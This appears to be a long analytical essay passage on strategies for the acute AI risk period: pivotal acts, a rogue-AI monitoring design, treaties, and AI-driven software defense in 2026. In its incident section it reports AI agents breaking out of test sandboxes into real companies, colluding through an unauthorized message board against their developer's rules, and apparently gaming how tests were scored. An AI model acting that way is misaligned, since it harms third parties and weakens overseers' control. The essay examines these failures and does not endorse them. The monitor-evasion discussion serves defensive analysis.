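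Another commenter objected to ruling out pivotal acts in advance. A process involves more steps and actors, which can make it harder to see which step is supposed to save the world, and committees can delay a careful project until a careless one overtakes it. The commenter distinguished two meanings of "safer". A project that avoids drastic action is less likely to cause a disaster itself, but a disaster may become more likely overall. Critch shows fairly convincingly that a process is safer in the first sense. Whether it is safer overall depends on how many years the world has, which his essay doesn't discuss.

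### Whether a rogue AI could disable the monitors

To aim the emitters, somebody would have to build a system that monitors the world's computers and recognizes a rogue AI. The rogue AI would have a strong reason to attack that system first.

A security engineer posting as "anonymousaisafety" thought Yudkowsky had exaggerated the danger of Rowhammer, an attack that accesses a computer's memory so intensively that nearby bits flip. An attacker has to know the exact hardware and software, run code on the target, and continue uninterrupted for minutes to days. Eight years after Rowhammer's discovery, the engineer knew of no use of it outside research. Engineers can already build computers that are effectively impossible to hack remotely. These machines run fixed programs and accept very few inputs, and several of them can compare results so that an error in one does no harm.

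A second participant pointed out that a detector of rogue AI could hardly be so simple. It would have to read whatever an attacker sent, process it in complicated ways, and probably take frequent updates. The engineer agreed that reading an attacker's messages was the real difficulty, and sketched a design to contain the damage:

- Many separate computers inspect internet traffic.
- Each can report only through a simple device that fills in a fixed form, with entries such as the location and the reason for suspicion.
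- The forms go to a central computer that has no connection to the internet.
- Each inspecting computer also signals about a hundred times a second that it is still running, so the central computer notices if one crashes.
- People review every alert before the system acts on it.

An attacker who took over one of the inspecting computers could send a false report or hold back a true one, but would find it very hard to reach the central computer. The design therefore seems to handle security well, but it does much less for detection. The engineer observed that the system could fail without anyone hacking it, because a detector that doesn't recognize a rogue AI is as useless as one that the AI has silenced. The engineer also doubted that "evidence of a rogue AI" describes any recognizable behavior, since human criminals, spies and security researchers all break into computers too. The Hugging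 Face break-in began inside a test that OpenAI was running.

False alarms are a further problem. Suppose, for illustration, that the system checks ten million computers once a day and wrongly accuses one in a million:

10,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 10 false alarms a day

Human reviewers could probably handle ten false alarms a day. But a fast-moving AI could do a lot of damage between daily checks, and checking every minute with the same error rate would produce 14,400 false alarms a day. The operators could make the system less sensitive and miss more rogue AIs, or let it shut AIs down without review. Better detection methods would help, but they would have to keep improving as AI did. The second participant noted that each update would give a rogue AI another chance to compromise the system, for instance by hacking the programmers who wrote the update.

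Firing by mistake would be serious. The engineer believed that non-nuclear pulse weapons still rely on explosive warheads, which would make the emitters much like missiles. If the system flagged a computer in Russia or China, it would have to fire an emitter into that country.

### How much of the immune system survives

A government can shut down a data center on its own territory without using a missile. It can require the operator to keep a tested way of cutting the power, and name an official authorized to order a shutdown. Many countries could do this separately without frightening one another, so this part of Critch's plan can still be carried out as a process rather than a pivotal act. It would help when people already knew that an AI was misbehaving and where it was running.

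The shutdown system would not help against an AI that had copied itself onto thousands of ordinary computers and was behaving inconspicuously, because nobody knows how to build a detector for it. It also would not help if a government wanted its dangerous AI to keep running. Answering Yudkowsky's questions reduces the proposed immune system to a set of emergency switches in countries willing to use them. Those switches are worth having and fairly cheap, but they wouldn't end the acute risk period.

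Under the plan, inspectors must recognize a rogue AI after somebody has built it. They could more easily look for the chips needed to build it, because a large training run uses thousands of specialized chips and a great deal of electricity, whatever the resulting AI's goals.

### MIRI's draft treaty

In 2017 MIRI expected AI systems to end the acute risk, and Yudkowsky still did in 2022. MIRI's researchers now propose an international ban that needs no powerful AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), published by MIRI's technical governance team in November 2025, contains the text of such a ban. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people kept using existing AI.

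The draft treaty would limit the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Above 10²² operations, developers would need approval and inspectors would monitor the run. Above 10²⁴, training would be illegal. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times that many operations to train. Owners would also have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s (about $500,000 for all 16 in 2025) into a monitored facility.

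The two limits fit together. If an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second and a training run uses half of that capacity, 16 of them perform 8 × 10¹⁵. To reach the legal maximum, an unmonitored group of that size would need

10²⁴ ÷ (8 × 10¹⁵) = 125 million seconds, or about four years

But better algorithms have been cutting the operations needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. After four years at that rate, the same result would take 81 times fewer operations, and the 16 chips could produce it in about 18 days. The draft therefore also bans research that makes general AI more capable or cheaper to train, and research into more efficient AI chips. Inspectors would interview researchers and track where they work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 such researchers, which is few enough for governments to track.

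Scher and colleagues considered relying on defensive technology but rejected it, partly because, like Byrnes, they think attack may be easier than defense. They call it "overwhelmingly likely" that at least one new technology will be catastrophically dangerous and too hard to defend against. They may be right, but they offer no estimate for any particular weapon.

### How the treaty would deal with cheating and refusal

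The draft answers the questions Yudkowsky asked Critch. An Executive Council, initially the United States and China, administers its rules and decides by consensus. A technical body monitors the chips, and both countries also use their own intelligence services. A government suspected of cheating has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself.

Countries that break the rules or refuse to join face trade restrictions, frozen assets and visa bans. If those fail, or if there is no time for them, any member may take what the draft calls Protective Actions, which include hacking AI projects to sabotage them, seizing chips, and launching military strikes on AI hardware. The member must publicly explain what it is attacking and why, limit harm to civilians where practical, and stop once the danger has passed. It may not annex territory or use the threat as an excuse to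 change a government. As precedents, the draft cites the American and Israeli air strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025 and Stuxnet, a computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges.

A country may leave the treaty with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large groups of chips and its chipmaking equipment. Other members could still attack it afterward if it tried to build superintelligence.

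Oddly, these rules make a short-notice inspection easier to block than a military strike. An inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites. The council reviews a strike only after it has happened, and the country that carried it out may have a veto in that review. Governments negotiating a real treaty would probably want to reverse this.

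Members would promise not to treat a legitimate Protective Action as a provocation or to retaliate. Countries outside the treaty would have made no such promise, and they are the most likely to be attacked. Striking a small state's only large data center might end the dispute, but striking a nuclear power that had refused to join could start a war, so the plan depends heavily on getting every nuclear power to join. Scher and colleagues expect American and Chinese pressure to bring in nearly all the others.

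They present the draft as a goal to build toward, because the political will for it does not exist. A shorter account, MIRI's *Summary* (2026), describes a gradual route. The two governments would start by promising not to use AI against each other's critical infrastructure and by counting the chips in their own countries. They would then warn each other of large training runs, test inspection methods together, and only later negotiate binding limits.

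Waiting has a downside, however. The draft mostly controls training, and its drafters warn that governments will need more intrusive controls on how people run models if somebody trains one that can do much of the work of AI research. AI already does some of that work, so a treaty signed in 2028 might have to go well beyond the 2025 text.

### Plan A

Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, published a different proposal in July 2026. According to their *AI 2040* announcement, they call it Plan A because it is a recommendation and not a prediction. It is a scenario in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), its methods are slowing research, forcing AI laboratories to be more open, and spreading power across more companies and countries.

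Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, describes the mechanics in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, find the existing ones, and move nearly all of those to data centers that each side's auditors can inspect. The planners expect to locate 98.5 percent of existing chips and calculate that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

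Up to this point Plan A resembles MIRI's treaty, but it would then let AI development continue under a limit that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they would pause at AIs about as capable as the best human experts. Developers would put enormous numbers of these AIs to work on alignment in secure data centers, while AIs from other companies and countries monitored them. Plan A therefore starts as a ban but later depends on powerful AI doing trustworthy work, as Carlsmith's sweet spot does, with a treaty to keep AI development in that sweet spot.

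Alexander's main argument against a much longer halt is that such agreements break down. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired in 2026. Chips and algorithms would also keep improving until small groups could train dangerous AI in secret. MIRI's research ban is meant to prevent that, but it would have to work for decades.

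Plan A has no single global regulator. Each country regulates its own companies, while everyone can see how all the companies train their AI. To discourage cheating, the United States builds its new data centers in Mongolia and China builds its own in Canada, so that each side can destroy the other's without bloodshed. The chips also stop working unless the rival keeps sending them coded permission. According to 80,000 Hours, the planners put the chance of Plan A or something like it happening at 5 to 20 percent, and even if it happens, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe.

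The arrangement has to be reliable, because Plan A would make a breakdown more dangerous. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* points out that total computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The planners estimate that each tenfold increase would make a runaway burst of AI self-improvement about five times faster. If it would have taken a year at the start of the deal, then

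in 2033: 365 days ÷ 5² ≈ 15 days

in 2040: 365 days ÷ 5⁴ ≈ 14 hours

A government would have to detect the cheating, decide what to do and destroy the data centers within that time. Under Plan A, it might well hesitate to punish a cheat for fear of losing its own data centers, and Forethought calculates that the factories and robots at risk would eventually make up most of the economy. In nuclear deterrence, by contrast, the fear of losing its own cities stops a country from attacking.

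Forethought suggests that governments could program AI systems to bomb the data centers without human approval as soon as they detected a violation. This would bring back the automatic version of Critch's immune system and its problem of false alarms. Forethought's other suggestion seems much safer. Governments could stop building computing power and let AI improve slowly through better software, so that a breakdown would leave less hardware for anyone to misuse. But secret projects can copy software more easily than chips, and the resulting AIs might be harder to understand.

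It is also unclear what would count as a violation. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique on LessWrong, points out that radar can detect a missile launch, whereas governments might have to rely on a panel of experts who disagree about whether an AI project is dangerous. Plan A doesn't specify how governments would settle such disputes before they resorted to destruction. In one episode of the scenario, the two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until they agree to ban a new training method. One of the planners replied that they had left out the details deliberately, and that openness and mutual vulnerability would still be better than the current situation. That may be true, but a government would probably want to see a procedure for settling disputes before it gave a rival the power to wreck its economy.

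Countries other than the United States and China would get a share of the benefits but very little say. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands have their own interests and bargaining power, since their companies make the chips or the machines that produce them. Canada and Mongolia also have both, since they would be agreeing to host a foreign power's most valuable targets.

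### Whether a treaty would be a pivotal outcome

A treaty that kept everyone from building superintelligence until people had solved alignment would be a pivotal outcome in Critch's sense. It would decisively change humanity's course, and it would be the work of many governments, companies and inspectors. MIRI's gradual route is a good example of a pivotal process, because either side could stop at any stage before the binding limits. The later stages look more like a pivotal act carried out by two actors. A country threatened with an air strike for refusing to give up its chips would see little difference between a threat from a coalition and one from a single power.

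If the treaty worked, it would also undermine part of Yudkowsky's 2022 argument. He reasoned that stopping every other AI project would take abilities humans lack. MIRI's own researchers now write that their agreement would be technically sufficient "if implemented today", using inspectors, customs records and existing weapons. They think governments aren't willing to implement it. An AI that could design molecular machines would not make governments willing, though it might let somebody act without that willingness.

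The treaty would achieve only a delay if it collapsed after ten years and nobody had made progress on alignment. If Plan A collapsed in 2040 with the data centers still standing, people would have gained ten years for safety research, but on Forethought's figures they might then have less than a day to stop whoever moved first.

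## Finding and repairing software flaws with AI in 2026

A company can repair its own software without waiting for several governments to agree, as a treaty requires. Since April 2026, AI developers have given selected defenders early access to models that are very good at finding security flaws, so that the defenders can fix those flaws before attackers have equally good models. None of these programs set out to end the acute risk period, but they are the closest thing so far to a real trial of Drexler's idea that defensive AI services could arrive before the threat.

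### How Anthropic restricted its Mythos model

The trial began on April 7, when Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it had trained Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. Mythos Preview could find software flaws, and work out how to exploit them, better than all but the most skilled people. It found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for tight security, and another in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching it.

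Anthropic gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. It promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people.

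In August, Anthropic began offering business customers the successor model, Mythos 5, in a form that Drexler would recognize as a service. According to The Next Web (2026), a customer points it at a codebase and gets back a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but cannot ask the model to write an attack. A person has to approve each repair. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, Anthropic also promised $35 million in credits, mostly for people repairing open-source software. In October the company moved its Glasswing partners into one of three access tiers, for which other security teams can apply.

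This service limits what its users can ask for, but the model behind it can still write attacks, so Anthropic has to control who can reach the model. By early June, Anthropic had already failed to do so once. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Mythos is too dangerous for the public* noted that unauthorized users had gained access to Mythos. Even the permitted output could be dangerous, because anyone can download a popular open-source program, and a list of its weak points is useful to attackers as well as to its maintainers.

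Anthropic quickly corrected one early mistake. Its first agreements required partners to keep findings confidential, which could have left smaller organizations unaware of flaws in software they used. In May, a member of Congress wrote to Anthropic that no contract should stop anyone from warning others about urgent risks (Quartz, 2026). Anthropic began letting partners share flaws publicly that month, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*.

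### The government's part in deciding access

At first Anthropic itself chose which defenders could use Mythos. Within a month the White House had asked it not to give the model to anyone else, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. Officials seemed to fear that the wrong people would gain access to the model's abilities, and that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve both the government and more customers. They had no specific legal authority to block a release. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

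On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of one model: Fable 5, with strong safeguards, for the public, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for selected defenders. Three days later the US government issued an export control order requiring Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both versions for everyone.

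A report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, prompted the order. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models, including one from Moonshot, could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but if it is right, the order deprived defenders of a tool without hindering attackers much. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Fortune, 2026). It lifted the controls four days later, though Anthropic was still negotiating with officials about access for its foreign partners.

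OpenAI faced similar pressure when the government asked it to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

Reversing a bad order within 18 days is fast for a government. But foreign hospitals and power companies had no say in the decision and could not have predicted it. Any defense that depends on one country's companies has this weakness. Anthropic asked for a law that sets clear technical standards for blocking a release. It also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models, so the government will probably have more influence next time, with or without such a law.

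### Other developers' programs

OpenAI began giving its GPT-5.5-Cyber model to "critical cyber defenders" a few weeks after Glasswing started, and now runs an early-access program called Daybreak. Google joined Glasswing and also has its own tools. In October 2025 its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, announced CodeMender, an agent that finds flaws and writes repairs. Over the previous six months CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects, and human researchers had reviewed each one.

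The Chinese company Z.ai followed in August with GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai first gave the model only to selected security partners. The company then released the weights for anyone to download. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai also published a ledger of 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, including parts of Linux.

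Z.ai's ledger is encouraging for Drexler's side. Chinese and American organizations run much of the same open-source software, so a repair suggested by either country's AI protects both, without a treaty or single controller to arrange it. But Z.ai then released a capable model that attackers anywhere can use and nobody can recall, and there was no treaty or controller to prevent the release.

### More flaws than people can repair

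The partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws after about a month, according to a May progress report also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic had meanwhile scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, and it publishes the results on a dashboard that tracks each stage from discovery to repair (Anthropic, 2026). VPN Central's *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview found over 10,000 serious security flaws* recorded some of the dashboard's figures in May, which allows a comparison with later ones.

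| Flaws in open-source software | May 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Repaired | 97 | 629 |
| Reported and still unrepaired | 1,499 | 4,458 |

In those five months or so, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers repaired about three. Most of the possible flaws never reached a maintainer, because outside security firms first have to reproduce them and judge how serious they are. The firms had checked 6,376 by November and confirmed 94 percent, so false alarms are a small part of the problem. Many of the maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

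Organizations that pay people to repair their own code did far better. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Business customers using another of Anthropic's models repaired more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

Yudkowsky's search for a weak pivotal act passed over jobs such as finding software flaws. A shortage of skilled workers used to limit this work, and AI has largely removed that shortage. Defenders then faced a shortage of people to check the findings, write repairs that break nothing else, and get users to install them. AI can write many of the repairs, but somebody still has to trust them enough to install them on a hospital's computers.

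The flaws in the growing backlog existed before anyone listed them, some for decades, so its growth does not mean that software is getting worse. However, more people could soon be able to find such flaws.

### Repairing flaws within the head start

In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at security work, level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. The gap may be narrowing. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated it at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. GLM-5.3's lag also varies by task. On the benchmarks that eWeek reported, it matched Mythos 5 at finding known flaws (84.5 percent against 83.8) but did much worse at turning flaws into attacks (54.4 percent against 78.0).

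How much defenders can do with this time depends on how quickly they repair things. Suppose, for illustration, that the number of unrepaired flaws falls exponentially. The share left after *t* days is then e^(−*t*/τ), where the time constant τ is the average wait for a repair. With a head start of 195 days, the middle of Barry's range, the two cases are:

τ = 90 days: e^(−195/90) ≈ 11 percent left

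τ = 365 days: e^(−195/365) ≈ 59 percent left

Out of 10,000 flaws, attackers would find about 1,100 still open in the first case and 5,900 in the second. If the head start were only 120 days, near the bottom of AISI's range, they would find about 2,600 and 7,200.

Anthropic's dashboard gives a rough idea of which case is closer to the truth. In May, 1,499 reported flaws were waiting for a repair. Maintainers made 532 more repairs by November 2, about 164 days later. Even if every one of those went to a flaw on the May list, 967 were still open, and the time constant was at least

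164 ÷ ln(1,499 ÷ 967) ≈ 374 days

For volunteer-run software, an average repair time of one year is slightly optimistic. The true figure may be somewhat better, because Anthropic misses some repairs that maintainers don't announce, and some reports are false alarms or concern flaws not worth fixing. Maintainers also repair serious flaws faster than the rest. Anthropic's average of two weeks to patch a serious flaw looks far more reassuring, but it presumably covers only flaws that have already been patched.

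The curve also depends on the number of findable flaws staying fixed, but that number grows as models improve. Mozilla found 271 flaws in one version of Firefox with Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Anthropic's previous best model. Attackers' models will improve in the same way. In the spring, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks on computer networks. AISI built a harder one, and *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models have now beaten that too.

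Who may use Mythos is still worth arguing about, because Mozilla did more than a year's repairs in a month of restricted access. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, goes too far in treating the rapid progress of open models as a reason to end that argument. But restriction helps only for a limited time, and the two weeks in June when nobody could use Mythos 5 were 7 percent of a 195-day head start.

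A head start of 195 days, counted from the launch of Glasswing, ended on October 19. Later that month, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) reported that people were already calling the month "Black October" after a wave of disclosures of critical flaws. The timing is probably a coincidence, and a disclosure can mean that a defender found the flaw first. Lambert thought the strain on emergency security teams looked like a sign that the system was working. But the strain also suggests that the heavy repair work was far from over when the head start ended.

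### Repairs that help attackers or break things

A repair can also help attackers, because open-source projects often publish a change to their code before users receive the updated program, and anyone can infer the flaw from the change. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested how far an open-weight model could get with this information. They gave GLM-5.3 up to 48 hours to attack each of six Firefox versions that Mozilla released between September 17 and October 26. It succeeded against all six for about $1,000 each, though preparing the experiment had cost more than $100,000.

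Mozilla is one of the best examples of a defender that used its head start well. It wrote in *The zero-days are numbered* that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". But Firefox was still vulnerable to a cheap attack by a model that anyone can download. Google's Chrome resisted the same model when a similar amount was spent on attacking it, so this vulnerability isn't inevitable, although Ament and colleagues warn that better instructions or a stronger model might succeed. They told Mozilla about an unpublished flaw that their attacks on the newest versions of Firefox had used, and Mozilla fixed it in its October 27 release.

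Developers can respond by sending out repairs faster, and both browsers now update every week, but this leaves less time for testing. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike, later a Glasswing partner, sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within an hour and a half, but technicians had to fix many computers by hand.

Something similar may have contributed to the outages that hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency within a week in November 2026. The Associated Press (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, reported that the government and the companies had no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the failures. Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage. But the director of national intelligence blamed the security agency's outage on the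 rush to patch flaws that AI had found.

These failures limit how far defenders can shorten the average wait. If one repair in a thousand breaks something important, an organization that installs 5,000 a year should expect five such failures. More testing would prevent some of them but leave the flaws open for longer. Organizations can usually undo a bad repair, which makes it a much better mistake than most of those in Yudkowsky's or Critch's plans. But an outage at a hospital or in an air traffic system can still do serious harm.

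### Security tests that reached real companies

The models themselves caused the most worrying failures. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had communicated through an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test.

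Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by its own models between late July and early September. Its testers had told the Claude models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet, and they entered real organizations' systems. Anthropic judged in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these cases. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

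The models' abilities should not have surprised anyone. *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (Barry, 2026) concludes that benchmarks and expert opinion had already pointed to models capable of such an attack. The developers had misjudged how well their own barriers would hold.

The agents were doing bounded work in Drexler's sense, since each had a task and a limited time to do it. These bounds limited what the agents were supposed to achieve much more than how they achieved it, which is safe for translation but poorly suited to hacking. A test designer who wants to know whether a model can break into computers has to reward it for breaking in, and then relies on a network setting to keep it from doing so outside the test.

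METR's finding also counts against Drexler's argument that many systems dividing the work are unlikely to deceive people together. Hundreds of the Hugging Face agents found a way to cooperate against rules their developer had set, though they were not plotting to take over anything. Anyone who plans to use copies of a model to check one another should now assume that the copies will try to communicate.

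Passive safety is a stricter standard than bounded work, and the best security models no longer meet it. Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear core fits them fairly well, because they are safe only to the extent that developers control who uses them, what they can reach and what they will do. Each of those controls failed at least once in 2026.

His stronger claim is that an AI capable of helping enough would kill everyone if it failed. The 2026 models are well short of that. The companies stopped the break-ins, told outsiders about them and continued using the models to repair software. So in computer security, at least, there has been a range of ability in which AI could do work beyond any human team and people could still survive its failures. Carlsmith's plan depends on a similar range for alignment research, but nobody has yet shown that one exists. Even in computer security, the pace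 of improvement on AISI's tests suggests that models may not stay within this range for long.

### What secure software does about dangerous AI

People could correct nearly everything in these programs. Anthropic changed its confidentiality rule, the government withdrew its order, and software companies could reverse repairs that went wrong. No one had to seize or destroy property, and a country that distrusted the effort could decline the updates. The main irreversible step was releasing the weights of a capable model, which was not part of the defense.

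Software is unusually easy to defend because one repair can protect every computer that installs it. Success with software is therefore weak evidence that defenders could protect the world against engineered biological viruses in the same way.

Secure software also doesn't stop anyone from building a dangerous AI. A laboratory with its own chips and researchers doesn't need to break into other people's computers. Better security helps more narrowly, by making it harder for a thief to steal a leading model's weights, or for an escaped AI to copy itself onto other machines and pay for its growth with stolen money. If there were five independent routes to a takeover, each with a 10 percent chance of working, completely closing the software route would lower the total risk from 41 to 34 percent.

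Glasswing is therefore not a weak pivotal act by Yudkowsky's standard. It better supports Christiano's view that many useful projects can each remove some of the danger. But Glasswing does not reduce the number of actors who could build a dangerous AI, so the total risk could rise even if every computer in the world became harder to attack.

Foreign governments may also see a program like Glasswing as more threatening than an air filter. By November, Anthropic had a private list of nearly 38,000 possible flaws in software used worldwide, and it had promised to share information with a US government clearinghouse for software flaws. It publishes a coded fingerprint of each finding that it has reported or plans to report. Outsiders can later check the details against the fingerprint, but they can't use it to tell who else saw the finding in the meantime. The April announcement also argued that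 the United States and its allies must keep "a decisive lead in AI technology", partly because of what Mythos could do. A Chinese official could reasonably worry about that lead even while accepting the program's repairs to Linux.

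## Announced bids for dominance and the threat of sabotage

People can respond to a plan for stabilizing the world as soon as they hear of it, possibly years before any of it works. Drexler's sketch relied on preparing without opposition, and announcing the plan is one of the likelier ways to provoke it. Other AI laboratories can do little in response except speed up their own work, but governments can also attack the project.

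### How the intention changes a laboratory

In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, Critch imagines an organization that plans a pivotal act, such as destroying competitors' data, sending tiny robots to wreck their hardware, running machine-written media campaigns against them, or showing them what it could do and telling them to close down "or else". He expects the plan to do harm long before anyone has AGI.

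The first problem is that if the team hires people who are willing to attack others' property, other institutions won't want to work with them. As the team grows, its members no longer know one another well. A new employee who questions the plan sounds like an outsider, and colleagues start to wonder who might turn against it. If the team gets a powerful technology, its members will feel pressure to use it before competitors can stop them or prepare a defense, which gives them a strong reason to skip the last round of safety tests.

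Rivals learn of the plan from people who change jobs. They may fear for their physical safety as well as their business, because an attack on their hardware could go wrong and hurt them. They also have more reason to race, since the winner would decide whose ideas about safety everyone has to live with. Critch worries even about people who say as a joke that some laboratory should melt all the chip factories as soon as it has AGI. He has met people who explained when pressed that they didn't mean it, and at least a dozen who did.

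Critch's prediction is plausible, but he has no example of a laboratory that tried this. Defenders of the pivotal act reply that rivals race anyway, and Critch's own essay gives them some support. He reports that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to hold the pivotal act philosophy, yet all three have raced hard since. An announced plan to destroy competitors would probably do little to speed up a company that is already going as fast as it can. It would matter more to a cautious company willing to let a trusted rival go first.

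Defenders also reply that governments may not act in time. In 2022 they pointed to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. Governments had not banned it, even though Covid had just shown how much harm a pandemic can do and no large industry depended on the research. Defenders concluded that a worldwide agreement on AI was so unlikely that acting alone would be the better choice, even after allowing for all the harm Critch describes. This is the right comparison, but Critch lists the harms of planning to act alone without estimating how likely regulation is to work.

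But the defenders' estimate is also incomplete, because the intention to carry out the act can reduce its chance of success. A government that believes a company is about to attack data centers can raid the company first. A reader of Critch's essay described a trade-off in which a group with less political ability needs more technical ability, and vice versa. Announcing a pivotal act reduces the group's political ability, so it would need an even more powerful AI.

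Some defenders have suggested a compromise in which nobody would found an organization to perform a pivotal act, but a careful team that happened to gain the ability should use it. This would avoid years of building a team around the plan. It wouldn't remove the fear, because once people had publicly agreed on the rule, rivals would suspect every leading laboratory.

### The prediction that governments will sabotage a bid

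Foreign governments may treat a company's plan as its country's plan. After DeepMind's AlphaGo program mastered the board game Go, Chinese military researchers repeatedly linked the company's abilities to American state power, according to a study cited in *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026). DeepMind is based in London but owned by an American company.

The best-known account of what governments might do is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Scale AI co-founder Alexandr Wang. The paper predicts that if one state makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence, its rivals will sabotage the project before it is finished, because the bidder could dominate them if it kept control of the AI and would endanger everyone if it lost control. The paper calls the resulting standoff "mutual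 assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

Hendrycks and colleagues' main example is a proposal by an American congressional commission for a Manhattan Project to build superintelligence. Such a project would gather AI chips and top researchers in a desert compound, visible to satellites and within reach of missiles. Many of the researchers would have to be Chinese nationals. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that China would wait for the result without acting. They note that even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who was usually a pacifist, once proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s.

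They list five levels of escalation:

1. Espionage against the developers' offices, messages and personal devices.
2. Covert sabotage, such as stealing a model's weights, degrading its training or making chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks that delete code or disable data centers and their power plants.
4. Physical attacks on those data centers or power plants.
5. Broader hostilities, including attacks on many data centers and threats against things unrelated to AI.

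Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles would probably be unnecessary. Training results are hard to predict even without interference, so a saboteur could make damage look like an ordinary failure. They also think a bidder couldn't easily protect itself, because an underground data center would take three to five times as long to build, and rivals could sabotage it during construction.

"Superintelligence Strategy" recommends that governments keep AI projects vulnerable to sabotage and manage that vulnerability. Each government would explain which projects it would attack and how. Companies would build large data centers far from cities, and inspectors would identify those that only run ordinary AI services, so that nobody attacked them by mistake. The standoff would give the great powers time to develop superintelligence slowly, under joint supervision, and share the benefits. It would achieve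 some of what Yudkowsky wants from a pivotal act, but through threats from several governments.

### Seeing the bid in time

Sabotage can deter a bid only if rivals notice the bid. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argued that spies would concentrate on chips and data centers and miss better algorithms. DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025, partly because its developers had needed much less computing power than their American competitors. Rivals might also see a bid where there is none. If China stockpiled chips for a nationwide cloud service, American analysts might conclude that it was close to superintelligence. Each government would know that the other could make this mistake, which would give both a reason to strike first.

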